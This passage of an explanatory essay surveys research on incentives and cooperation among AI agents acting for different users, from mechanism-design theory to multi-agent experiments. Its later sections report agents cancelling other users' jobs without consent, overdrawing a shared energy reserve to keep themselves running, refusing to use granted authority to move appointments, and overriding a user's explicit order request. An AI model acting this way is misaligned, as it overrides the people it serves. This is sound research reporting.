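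But this depends on every agent having a guaranteed minimum of reciprocity. If some agents may be selfish, the rule must again make honesty serve a selfish agent's own interest. A designer who cannot rule out selfish agents is therefore better off removing the agents' influence on one another than relying on their goodwill.

### Fixed prices and concerns that only break ties

Another approach needs no knowledge of how values are distributed. *Nonbossy Mechanisms* (Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang, 2023) begins with a broker who represents two clients in the same auction. The broker must get the best result for each client, but when two bids are equally good for client A, the broker may choose the one that helps client B. A company whose AI agents bid for several users at once could be in the same position.

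A mechanism is *nonbossy* if no agent can change what others receive or pay without changing its own outcome or payment. The second-price auction is bossy, because a loser can change the winner's price and still lose. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that, for a single item, only one kind of voluntary mechanism is nonbossy and makes honesty the best choice for a selfish agent whatever the others do. In this mechanism, the seller approaches the agents in a fixed order and offers each one a fixed price, and the first to accept gets the item.

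Nonbossiness protects only against concern for others that breaks ties, when an agent's options are equally good for itself. Suppose an item is offered to agents in turn at a price of 6, and the first agent values it at 10 and the next at 14. The first agent gains 4 if it accepts, and the next gains 8 if the first declines. If the first agent puts weight α on the next agent's gain, it declines when 8α > 4, that is, when α > 1/2. Nonbossiness doesn't prevent this because the agent changes its own outcome by declining.

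In this case the departure does some good, since the item goes to the agent that values it more. With equal prices, an agent with an α below 1 would never decline in favour of one that values the item less. With unequal prices it might. If the next agent values the item at 9 and would pay only 2, it would gain 7, so the first agent declines once its α exceeds 4/7. The item then goes to an agent that values it at 9 instead of one that values it at 10. Spite can also do harm. An agent with an α below −1/8 would pay 6 for an item it values at 5, just to keep it from an agent that values it at 14.

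Aradhye and colleagues arrive at the same fixed-price mechanisms from spite alone. Their agents put their own payoff first and try to lower others' payoffs only when doing so doesn't reduce their own. Even with this mild spite, fixed-price mechanisms are the only voluntary ways to sell one item that always make honesty the best strategy.

Two further results show how restrictive this is. Only the mechanism that never sells the item remains if we also require either that all bidders be treated alike or that the item never go to one bidder while another values it more. A fixed order favours whoever comes first, and an early bidder may take an item that a later one values more. Drawing the order by lot would at least give each bidder the same chance before the draw.

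The loss may still be tolerable. Suppose three bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 100. Giving the item to the bidder who values it most creates an average value of 75. If the seller instead offers it to each bidder in turn, at 62.5 to the first, 50 to the second and nothing to the third, the average is 69.5, a loss of about 7 percent. Aradhye and colleagues show that the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of similar bidders grows, because the seller can ask for a price near the top of the range and still expect someone to accept.

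The bonus auction treats bidders alike and gives the item to whoever values it most. The impossibility results don't rule it out because its bidders don't know one another's values, whereas Aradhye and colleagues require honesty to remain best even for a bidder that knows them all. In the bonus auction, a bidder that values the item at 80 and knows its rival will bid 40 could bid 41 and earn 47.2, instead of 31.6 from bidding honestly. The bonus auction would therefore fail if agents could look up one another's values, but fixed prices would still work.

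Decisions that affect everyone are harder. Paes Leme and colleagues consider a group that must choose one plan for all its members, who may value the plans in any way. They show that a nonbossy mechanism that keeps selfish agents honest must either let one agent decide or choose from at most two plans, and that payments don't help. The researchers on the cluster could hold a majority vote between two plans for the night, but with three plans they would have to give up some protection.

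### Using concern to get agents to take part

The mechanisms above are meant to work regardless of how much agents care about others. Daske and March (2024), in *Efficient incentives with social preferences*, instead make use of that concern. Each agent in their model puts a private weight on every other agent's payoff, and can weight some agents more than others. Daske and March prove that any group of at least three agents can choose the option with the highest total payoff through a mechanism that is voluntary and balances its budget. When agents are selfish, it is often impossible to meet all these conditions at once.

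The mechanism has two parts. One makes the decision and uses payments to cancel the effect of each agent's concern for other agents. The other is a side game that makes participation attractive.

In one example of a side game, two players are each equally likely to be selfish or to have an α of 1/2. If both report being selfish, each pays $1 to a third agent. If both report being altruistic, each receives $1 from the third agent. If their reports differ, the one who reported being altruistic pays the other $2.

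| Player | Own average payoff if honest | Other player's average payoff | Value to the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | +$0.50 | −$1.50 | 0.50 |
| α = 1/2 | −$0.50 | +$1.50 | 0.25 |

A false report would give the selfish player −0.50 and the altruist −0.25, so both report honestly. Both also want to play, although the game creates no money. The third agent breaks even on average and can charge each player 10 cents to take part. Everyone then expects to be better off by their own standard. The designer can raise the stakes until the side game is attractive enough to outweigh any reason to stay out of the main decision.

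Two agents can't do this alone. Each values a dollar for itself more than a dollar for the other, so each would have to expect to gain money, which is impossible if all the money comes from the two of them.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The weights must be uncertain, independent between agents and below 1, and the designer needs a good estimate of their averages and spread. Agents must be indifferent to risk and able to make payments of any size. Daske and March acknowledge that limits on payments would restrict the method.

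AI agents add a further difficulty, because their users bear the losses. The agent with an α of 1/2 is satisfied because the other player gains, but its user loses 60 cents on average, including the fee. Money moves from the users of considerate agents to the users of selfish ones. The agents take part voluntarily, but users who understood the mechanism might well refuse.

### When agents know about one another but cannot pay

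Agents that share a computing budget may have no money to exchange, but they may know a lot about one another's work. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026) considers a designer who wants to give a good to the agent that values it most. Each agent knows its own value and its neighbours' values in a network, and puts a weight α between 0 and 1 on what others get.

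The designer can punish agents only by destroying part of the good. Suppose two agents with an α of 1/2 know that a block of tokens is worth 14 to one and 10 to the other. If they agree on who values it more, that agent gets the whole block. If both claim it, each gets a third and the designer destroys the rest.

| Agent | Value of claiming when the other claims | Value of conceding |
|---|---|---|
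| Values the block at 14 | 6.33 | 5 |
| Values the block at 10 | 5.67 | 7 |

The agent with the higher value holds out, and the other prefers to concede. This is possible because they care about each other, since a selfish agent would never concede while it could still get a third.

Makihara proves that a designer can guarantee the right outcome in larger groups, whatever the agents believe about one another, exactly when at least two agents know everyone's value. The designer can then check their reports against each other. An agent that does not know another agent's value might believe that the other agent will win anyway, and would then have no reason to correct a false report about the rest. One fully informed agent is enough if agents never rule out any possibility consistent with what they know and with sensible play by the others. If the designer wants to maximise total welfare and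 the weights differ between agents, every agent must know every other agent's value.

These guarantees cover uncertainty about beliefs but not about α, which Makihara assumes everyone knows. The share each agent gets when both claim the good depends on α. If the two agents actually have an α of 0.2, the one that values the block at 10 gets 4.27 from claiming it and only 2.8 from conceding. Both then claim the block, a third of it is lost, and together the agents get 8 units of value instead of 14.

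## Can rules alone bring selfish agents to the best outcome?

Most of the newer models that Huang and colleagues tested chose as if they put almost no weight on others. A designer could therefore assume that α is zero and ask how much rules can achieve with purely selfish agents. In theory, rules can make full cooperation an equilibrium in an ordinary social dilemma.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of rule that can bring selfish agents to the best outcome. None of them forces an agent to cooperate or brings in outside money.

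The most direct approach is a *contract* that makes payments depend on what the agents do. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, both agents could agree that whoever defects pays the other 3. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 2 instead of 5, while cooperating brings 3. Against a defector, cooperating brings 3, while defecting brings only 1 because the two payments cancel out. Any payment above 2 makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other agent does.

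With *repetition*, the same agents meet again and can punish a defector later, as in grim trigger. With *reputation*, each agent meets a new partner every round and sees that partner's record. Records are harder to use than an agent's own memory of a partner, because an agent that punishes a defector gets a defection on its own record. Later partners can't tell whether it was punishing or being greedy unless they also know what the punished agent had done before.

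### How a mediator works

The remaining rule is *mediation*, in which agents can let a third party act for them. The mediator first publishes its whole plan. Each agent then decides whether to delegate or act for itself. Finally, the mediator sees who has delegated and acts for those agents.

A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The table shows this agent's payoff first, then the other's.

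| This agent | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| delegates | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| cooperates | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| defects | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is never worse for a selfish agent than defecting, and it is better if the other agent delegates too. The designer doesn't need to know α, because if one agent delegates, the other prefers to delegate at any α above −1 and up to 1.

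However, an agent that is sure the other will defect gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as it is under the other three rules. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each kind of rule can turn an outcome into an equilibrium if every player prefers that outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, though repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. The theorem doesn't guarantee that agents will find the better equilibrium.

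It also covers only outcomes that benefit everyone. On the shared cluster, the plan that runs all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's gives Rosa nothing. Her selfish agent has no reason to hand control of her build to a mediator with that plan, unless the others pay her or give her priority on another night.

### Which rules worked in practice

Tewolde and colleagues tested the four rules on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every model to maximise its own points. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game in which one player invests and the other may share the returns, and a game where each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other. Under mediation and contracts, each player proposed a mediator or contract, and the players voted to choose one.

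In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation.

| Rule | Average score | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 0.23 | – |
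| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Switching drove out GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, when there was no rule. Adding a rule made switching favour cooperation, but partly because switching removed models that used the rule badly. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 under mediation. It sometimes worked out that delegating was best but still chose at random to stay unpredictable.

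The models handled reputation poorly. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. A longer history, which helps in theory, made their results worse. In an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators make the new incentives explicit, whereas agents have to interpret a history. The study tested only one or two versions of each rule, so a reputation system with an agreed standard for judging past behaviour might do better.

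An average can also hide an unequal split. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The scores also leave out effects on anyone who isn't a player. In the game with two sellers, for example, cooperating means keeping prices high, so customers pay more.

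### Rules for choosing agents

A designer can also set rules one step earlier, when users choose which agents to deploy. Madmon and Tennenholtz point out in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that this choice is itself a game, because the performance of one user's agent depends on which agents other users choose.

In one example, two users deploy agents to bargain over a contract. Each can pay for a strong model or use a cheap one, and the second user can add a price-lookup tool that improves its bargaining position. If both users are selfish, both choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first user gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85. The ban raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest possible, but the second user gets slightly less and would have reason to oppose it.

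A platform can sometimes change users' behaviour by promising a bonus that it never has to pay. Suppose two users must each choose between free text and a structured format for their agents' messages. If both choose free text, the first gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If their choices differ, each loses 2. The platform promises a bonus of 8 to any user who chooses free text when the other doesn't. Free text is now the best choice for each user whatever the other does, so both choose it and neither collects the bonus. This works only if users believe that the platform would pay.

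Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied these ideas to data on bargaining between 13 language models, calculating which models selfish users would choose with and without intervention by the platform. Limiting users to a list of Gemini models raised the two users' total payoff by about 11 percent. But the list had to exclude one old Gemini model, because including it created another equilibrium that was worse than no restriction. Recommending a pair of models, and giving users vouchers if both followed the recommendation, raised the total by about 30 percent. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the original total.

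These are calculations from average payoffs, and no real users made the choices. The models are also several generations old. A platform would need similar data on current models to know which ones to exclude, and would have to collect more as new models came out.

### Two firms and an incomplete contract

All these rules need reliable information about what agents do, or control over it. Defection from a contract has to be detectable, a partner needs an accurate record, and a mediator must be able to carry out the whole action itself. Huang and colleagues ask what happens when an important part of an agent's behaviour leaves no evidence.

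In their example, two firms use AI agents to build software together. Each agent can contribute with high or low effort, or contribute nothing and still benefit from the result. A contract can require both firms to contribute, but nobody can verify how hard their agents work. This is an *incomplete contract*, an agreement that cannot distinguish or enforce everything that matters to the outcome.

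For their experiments, Huang and colleagues devised a way to add hidden effort to any suitable prisoner's dilemma. Applied to the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and multiplied by six to avoid fractions, it gives these payoffs once a contract ensures that both firms contribute:

| This firm | Other firm: high effort | Other firm: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| high effort | 16, 16 | 13, 18 |
| low effort | 18, 13 | 12, 12 |

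The total is highest, at 32, when both firms work hard, but this is not an equilibrium because either firm can gain 2 by working less. If both work less, either can gain 1 by working hard. In the stable outcomes, one firm works hard and the other works less, for a total of 31. If nothing settles which firm works hard, they may instead end up in an equilibrium where each does so with probability 1/3, and the average total is 28.

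Without a contract, selfish firms would both contribute nothing and get a total of 8. The contract therefore delivers most of the possible gain even though it can't cover effort.

If the firms care about each other's payoffs, that can close much of the remaining gap. A firm that puts weight α on the other's payoff keeps working hard when its partner does if 16 + 16α is at least 18 + 13α, which means α is at least 2/3. A lower α also helps. At α = 1/2, each firm works hard with probability 8/9 in the equilibrium where both choose at random, and the average total payoff is 31.7. So the firms don't have to be impartial to come close to the best outcome here, because the contract has already removed the greatest temptation.

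### States that a contract cannot tell apart

Huang and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of *states of the world*, the circumstances that determine which actions are best. Suppose that, during the project, customers turn out to need either very secure software, so both firms should test thoroughly, or a quick release, so both should skip most of the tests. The firms can observe which state they are in, but neither a court nor the software that enforces the contract can.

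The contract then has to treat the two states alike. A *partition* divides all possible states into groups called cells, and the contract's terms can depend on the cell but not on the state within it. A cell is *incontractible* if no single combination of actions is best in every state it contains. Here, thorough testing is best when customers need security but not when they need speed, so a clause that requires or forbids it will be wrong in one of the two states.

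The *cooperation gap* measures what this costs. For a mechanism M, it is

Δ(M) = the average, over all states, of (the highest possible welfare − the welfare of the best equilibrium under M).

If the right choice creates 10 units of welfare, the wrong one creates 6, and testing is the right choice half the time, a contract that always enforces testing creates 8 units on average. That leaves a gap of 2 from the best outcome.

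An incontractible cell produces a gap only if some firm is also tempted to do the wrong thing. If both firms earn most by doing what customers need, they can leave testing out of the contract and decide when the time comes.

Hidden effort is a slightly different problem, because high effort from both firms is best in every state. The contract does not distinguish between actions, even if the states are perfectly clear. Huang and colleagues treat both problems as incontractibility, but they need a separate argument for hidden effort.

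### How much the theorem proves

Their main theorem is that the gap is positive under every available mechanism if the setting has a property they call strict incontractibility. A setting has this property if, under every available mechanism, there is a positive probability of a state in which no best outcome is an equilibrium.

The proof takes only a few lines. In those states, even the best equilibrium falls short of the highest possible welfare, and in no state can an equilibrium exceed it, so the average loss is positive. The proof is correct, but the property already implies almost everything the theorem concludes. The claim that rules are not enough therefore depends on whether real settings have the property.

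Huang and colleagues give two conditions under which rules alone can't bring selfish agents to the best outcome in a strict social dilemma, where an agent always gains by defecting. The first is that some defection leaves the same evidence as cooperation. Any fine or reward based on that evidence is then the same in both cases, so it can't outweigh the gain from defecting. The second is that even the largest available penalty is smaller than that gain.

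Both conditions could easily hold for AI agents. An agent may control little money that a platform could take as a fine, and it may be hard to tell a careful code review from a superficial one. But platforms can record far more about software agents than employers can about people. The cluster's log already records which agent cancelled which job. Even partial evidence may be enough. If low effort makes visible faults more likely, a large enough penalty for those faults could deter it.

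The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised an older objection in 1999. They argued that people can write good contracts without describing every circumstance, as long as they can predict their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. For example, the two firms could agree to share their combined payoff equally. Each would then get 16 if both worked hard, 15.5 if only one did, and 12 if neither did, so a selfish firm would work hard whatever the other did. But the firms would have to verify each other's payoffs after subtracting the cost of effort, and a lazy firm could exaggerate that cost. Huang and colleagues answer Maskin and Tirole by citing economists who doubt that people can commit not to renegotiate when circumstances are complex.

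Huang and colleagues also claim that no mechanism can get below a certain minimum loss. This doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because the loss could be positive under every mechanism and still approach zero as the mechanisms improve. Their appendix supplies the missing step. Every mechanism fails in at least one state, so its average loss is at least p × γ, where p is the probability of the least likely state and γ is the smallest welfare loss from any outcome that isn't the best.

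This argument works if there are finitely many states and actions and agents don't choose at random in equilibrium. If they do randomize, an equilibrium might produce the best outcome 99.99 percent of the time and lose far less than γ on average. The minimum average loss can also be too small to matter. With 1,000 equally likely states and a γ of 1, it is only 0.001.

Huang and colleagues have also changed their wording. They wrote in the May 2026 version that no "realistic" mechanism could eliminate the loss, and in their conference abstract that no "common" mechanism could. Neither version rules out an unusual mechanism that works.

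They also show that agents who care enough about total welfare can close the gap if they know what the contract can't specify. If neither firm can tell whether customers need security or speed, impartial firms have to guess, just as the people writing the contract do. Closing the gap makes the best outcome an equilibrium, but a worse equilibrium may remain, as it did for the two considerate agents who got stuck on the wrong servers.

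### Agreements about hidden effort

Huang and colleagues then ran 27,000 one-shot games with five models. In each game, two copies of the same model played with the same instructions. Some pairs chose without communicating. Others could first negotiate an agreement for up to five turns, but the agreement could not mention effort. Half of these pairs were told that nobody would enforce the agreement. For the other half, a coding model turned the agreement into a program that could impose fines, transfer points or change an agent's choice, but could not see or change effort.

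The table gives the results for the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort. The measure is called efficiency, but it appears to be the percentage of games that ended in exactly the best outcome, with both agents cooperating at high effort.

| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| None | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
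| Maximise the group's total | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Agents told to be selfish did much better with enforcement. They cooperated in about 82 percent of choices, but often with low effort. Both agents worked hard in 38.9 percent of games, compared with the 11 percent expected if they settled into the equilibrium where each works hard a third of the time. The 38.9 percent figure understates the contracts' benefit, because it counts a game with one hard worker as a complete failure even if the total payoff is nearly the best possible. The selfish agents' average payoff was 63 percent of what agents earned without a contract when told to maximise the total payoff.

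When effort wasn't part of the game, agents told to be selfish and those told to maximise the total differed by only 16 percentage points under enforced contracts, and this could have been due to chance. When the game included hidden effort, the difference was about 60 points. This supports the idea that rules work less well when they cannot cover something important.

The middle row is harder to reconcile with the conclusion that agents must be prosocial. An agreement that nobody would enforce raised the share of best outcomes from 9.2 to 88.7 percent, and adding enforcement didn't raise it further. Yet four of these five models had seemed almost entirely selfish in games without an agreement. A selfish agent has no reason to keep a promise that can't be enforced, let alone to work hard when it hasn't promised to.

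One explanation is that the models tend to keep agreements, a tendency that α doesn't measure. Another is that they were following instructions, since a sample prompt includes the sentence "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms." Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by rerunning the games without that sentence. In either case, a designer may be able to get most of the benefit from an unenforced agreement as long as users don't tell their agents to be selfish. When agents were told to be selfish, the share of best outcomes under unenforced agreements fell to 10.4 percent. GPT-5.4 Mini reached the best outcome in 52 percent of its games, and the other four models never did.

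Expecting enforcement can still make agents more likely to comply. In a smaller test with Grok 4.1 Fast, Huang and colleagues kept the contract the same and changed only whether the agents believed anyone would enforce it. In games without hidden effort, violations rose from 4 percent to 27 percent when the agents thought nobody would.

The agents in the bottom row are fully impartial. They see every payoff and aim only for the highest total, so they just have to find the largest total in the table. Their near-perfect results show that the models can follow this instruction, but not how agents with an α of 0.3 or 0.5 would behave. In every hidden-effort game of this kind, once both agents cooperate, each needs an α of at least 2/3 to keep working hard when the other does. The upper end of the estimate for GPT-5.4 was only 0.26. The calculation for the two firms suggests that agents with an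 α between these two values could still get close to the best total, but the experiment didn't test any.

### Five fishers and a lake

The same researchers also ran 900 simulations in which five agents fish in a lake for up to 12 months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. In the simpler version, the remaining stock doubles after each month's fishing, up to that limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls too low, the fishery collapses.

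Suppose one agent takes 20 tons instead of its share of 10. The lake then recovers to only 80 tons, and the group must catch 20 tons less the next month to let it recover fully. If they share this loss equally, the greedy agent loses 4 of the 10 tons it gained, for a net gain of 6, while the others lose 16 in total. A selfish agent would therefore take the extra fish, but an agent with an α above 3/8 would not.

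The simulations didn't test such an agent either. Their six settings, numbered from 0 to 5, apparently give the number of agents out of five told to maximise the group's catch. The rest were told to maximise their own. When three agents maximise the group's catch, the average α is 0.6, but each agent's α is either 1 (fully impartial) or 0 (selfish).

Having five impartial agents instead of none raised the total catch by about 120 tons and kept the fishery going about four months longer. Unenforced contracts added about 30 tons. Enforced contracts reduced the catch by about 28 tons when the lake's growth was predictable, and made no clear difference when growth was random.

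When growth was predictable, the agents could have written a good contract by limiting each of them to 10 tons a month from a full lake. Instead, they often set limits far too low and then kept them after the lake had recovered. When an enforced contract was clearly wasteful, they renegotiated it in only 12 percent of rounds. The contracts did extend the average life of selfish groups' fisheries from 6.2 months to 8.3, but selfish agents still tried to catch more than the limit in 28 percent of rounds.

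Random growth is a better test of incomplete contracts only if the agents know something that the contract can't use. If nobody knows how fast the fish will multiply, a contract can set the same cautious limit that impartial agents would choose. The enforcement program also had access to the number of fish in the lake, so the agents could have made the limit depend on it.

Some of the same researchers also argue the converse. In workshop slides, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues write that "aligned individuals are not enough" and that groups of agents need well-designed institutions. In one set of the fishing simulations, for example, GPT-4o agents told to maximise the group's catch wrote enforced contracts for a lake with random growth. All five groups kept their fishery alive, but in three of them the agents' own rules kept the catch very low, at around one ton per agent at a time.

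## What happens when agents for different users must share by their own judgement?

Contracts and mediators can help, but many shared systems have neither. Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa share a cluster whose written policy fixes the total token budget but not whose jobs come first. The result therefore depends on how well each agent judges what the other users need, and on whether it acts on that judgement.

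One danger is that agents take too much of a shared resource. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that together wear out a resource they all need, though each is reasonably pursuing its own user's goal. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), agents overdrew a shared energy reserve when the only goal in their prompt was to keep themselves running. But agents can also waste a shared resource because none of them will decide who goes without.

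### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

Paliskara and colleagues compare three arrangements. A *coordinator* is a single agent that receives every user's request. In a *team*, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another. A *silent team* is a team whose agents cannot message one another. The researchers tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each.

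In 25 scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers share a token budget, as Nadia and her colleagues do. Three scenarios involve four programmers who each want a bug fix merged before a software release, but there isn't time to test every fix. In 24, urgent patients call a clinic whose calendar is already full. In the other 25, personal assistants put together a group food order or book a trip, and one user has made a specific request.

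The table gives results for two Claude models. The figures for tokens and bug fixes are the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic figure is the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. The figure for group orders is the percentage of runs in which the request was honoured.

| Shared resource | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
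|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Testing time | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
| Group order or trip | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

Silent teams reached only 7 and 2 percent with the token budget, and they rarely honoured the request in group orders. In the clinic, however, with four of the five models, silent teams did at least as well as teams that could send messages. Agents in the clinic could see one another's bookings and patient notes, and so could share information without messages.

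These gaps don't measure selfishness, because the coordinator knows what every user wants, can act without asking anyone, and has instructions to serve them all. An agent in a team has none of these advantages, and any of them could account for part of the difference. Paliskara and colleagues also screened the clinic scenarios to ensure a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle them, which may favour the coordinator.

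The researchers chose the value of each job, while the agents saw only what users wrote about deadlines and consequences. The exact values probably matter little, because when the researchers rescored the runs with 1,000 other sets of values that kept the same order of priority, the coordinator beat the team in almost the same number of scenarios.

### Waiting for someone else to decide

On Nadia's cluster, all 92 jobs start automatically and each needs 15 hours. Together they use 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget of 100 million runs out after a little over five hours, when every job is only about a third done. If no agent steps in, the users get almost nothing. Acting late also wastes tokens. Rosa's build uses 6 million an hour, so cancelling it an hour late wastes enough for three of Nadia's jobs.

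A selfish agent working for Nadia would quickly cancel Rosa's build, Omar's checks and five of Viktor's runs to make room for all of Nadia's runs. An impartial agent would probably do the same, because this also seems to be the best plan for the group. An agent that leaves everything running therefore isn't behaving selfishly, and caring more about the others wouldn't necessarily make it cancel anything.

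Yet many agents never tried to act. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that tried fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. Teams scored lower when fewer agents took part, when they started later, and especially when they used more tokens on work that was never finished.

The simulation may exaggerate the problem. Its agents take turns on a shared clock, so when one agent chooses to wait an hour, the hour also passes for agents that haven't had a turn yet. Agents on a real cluster could act while another waits.

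Other agents did act, but they cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without the owners' consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also judged whether the owners had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. So some takeovers may have been good for the group, though the agent should have announced them first. A user who finds a job missing in the morning may object even if the tokens went to something more important.

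Opus 5 also spread results across users more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. The researchers measured this with the *Jain index*:

J = (the sum of all users' results)² ÷ (the number of users × the sum of the squared results).

With four users, J is 1 if all do equally well and 0.25 if only one gets anything. Suppose each user's result is the share of their jobs' value that gets finished. The plan that runs all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's gives her 1 and him about 0.8, because his later runs add less, and J is about 0.5. A quota of 25 million tokens each raises J to about 0.64 but leaves two thirds of Nadia's jobs undone, so a more even split can be worse for the group. J also excludes runs in which nobody got anything, so it doesn't capture the most damaging effect of passivity.

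### Too reluctant to displace anyone

In the clinic, an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone's routine appointment. The office had instructed every agent, by memo, to give the slot to the sicker patient and inform the agent that had originally booked it, without asking that agent's permission.

Agents often didn't use this authority. When Opus 5's agents failed to get a patient seen in time, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. They did this for 75 percent of the missed patients when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, and for 57 percent when the facts came from several calls. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered a waiting list, advice on self-care or the emergency department.

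No value of α from 0 (selfish) to 1 (impartial) explains this refusal. Suppose a slot today is worth 10 to the urgent patient and the routine patient loses 1 by moving. The agent compares a gain of 10 with a loss of α × 1, so it should move the appointment for every α in that range. An agent that refuses is treating an existing booking as nearly untouchable, whatever the payoffs. Training or instructions that raise its concern for others might even strengthen this tendency, if the agent notices the patient it would displace more than the one it would help.

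Missing information also played a part. In one scenario, Dennis Ashfold, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, calls to postpone next week's blood test. His daughter later calls a different agent about her own inhaler and mentions that he has just started an antibiotic. The clinic advises testing him on the day he starts any drug that interacts with warfarin, but neither call alone shows that he needs a test today.

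When the facts were scattered like this, the success rate of GPT-5.6-sol's teams fell from 93 to 57 percent, while its coordinator's fell only from 97 to 93. But for 80 percent of the patients that Opus 5's teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run, compared with 47 percent for Sonnet 5. Better information sharing would therefore help Sonnet 5 more, while Opus 5's agents mainly needed to act on what they knew.

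Exchanging messages can even make teams less successful. In the runs that allow a direct comparison, Opus 5's teams succeeded with 81 percent of patients without messages and about 70 percent with them. Agents that can consult one another may spend time asking for agreement they don't need.

### Requests that arrive too late

In one of the food orders, four colleagues have $92 to spend. Darius has coeliac disease, and his notes ask the team not to spend the budget on the expensive certified gluten-free dishes for him. Two gluten-free side dishes are enough. An order that follows his wishes costs $91.90, so his agent has to pass his request to whichever agent places the order.

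It usually sent the request, as did the agents in the other scenarios. In 94 to 99 percent of completed orders and bookings, the confirming agent either belonged to the requesting user or had been sent the request. But an agent receives messages only at the start of its next turn, and by then it may have already placed the order. Only 47 to 67 percent of the confirming agents could see the request when they confirmed. These agents honoured it 56 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 19 to 36 percent for the rest.

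Agents also made changes that went directly against the request in 65 to 77 percent of runs, depending on the model. Some of these changes may have been well meant. An agent that adds a full meal for Darius is generous to him, but it ignores what he asked for and leaves less for the others. To share well, an agent needs both to know what other users want and to give it weight.

### Which remedies supply a rule and which change the agent

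For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a *lead*, an extra agent that has no jobs of its own and directs the others. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Both kinds of lead improved results at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Adding a lead provides the missing rule about who decides, without requiring the other agents to give up their loyalties.

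Teams of four and eight with a lead outperformed the coordinator when they had an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value. The comparison isn't quite fair, because every lead had instructions to put tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator only had instructions to do its best for everyone. A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have done better too.

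A lead can also worsen results. In the hardest bug-fix scenario, where all four fixes had to share one testing machine, a lead without further guidance lowered the result from 65 to 38 percent for Opus 5 and from 55 to 44 percent for Sonnet 5. The table shows the results of other additions across all three bug-fix scenarios.

| What the team received | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81 | 78 |
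| A charter to treat the four fixes as one release | 84 | 80 |
| The charter and a definition of value | 96 | 85 |
| The release manager's order of priority | 96 | 83 |
| The order, and an instruction to drop the last fix | 81 | 98 |
| The order, the instruction to drop the last fix, and a lead | 97 | 97 |

The charter asks agents to aim for the most valuable set of fixes in the release, even if their own user's fix is left out, which amounts to asking for impartiality. It hardly helped by itself, but it worked much better for Opus 5 once the researchers defined a fix's value by the harm its owner had described. This addition also warned agents not to argue for moving their own user's fix down the list, which suggests that some had been giving it too low a priority.

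The order of priority is an ordinary rule that an agent can follow without weighing anyone's interests. Opus 5's agents needed only the order. Sonnet 5's agents also needed to be told that the last fix was excluded, perhaps because the order alone doesn't rule out any agent's fix. Opus 5's results dropped when its agents were given the same instruction, but this may be chance, since most of these variants had only four or five runs per scenario. Someone with the necessary authority and knowledge also has to write the order, and four strangers on a shared system may have no release manager to do it.

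The clinic already had a rule about who should get a slot, so the remedy mostly changed how agents carried it out. The most effective instructions were to offer urgent patients nothing other than a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. Success rose from 71 to 95 percent for Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 percent for Sonnet 5. Both teams did better than their coordinators, which didn't receive these instructions.

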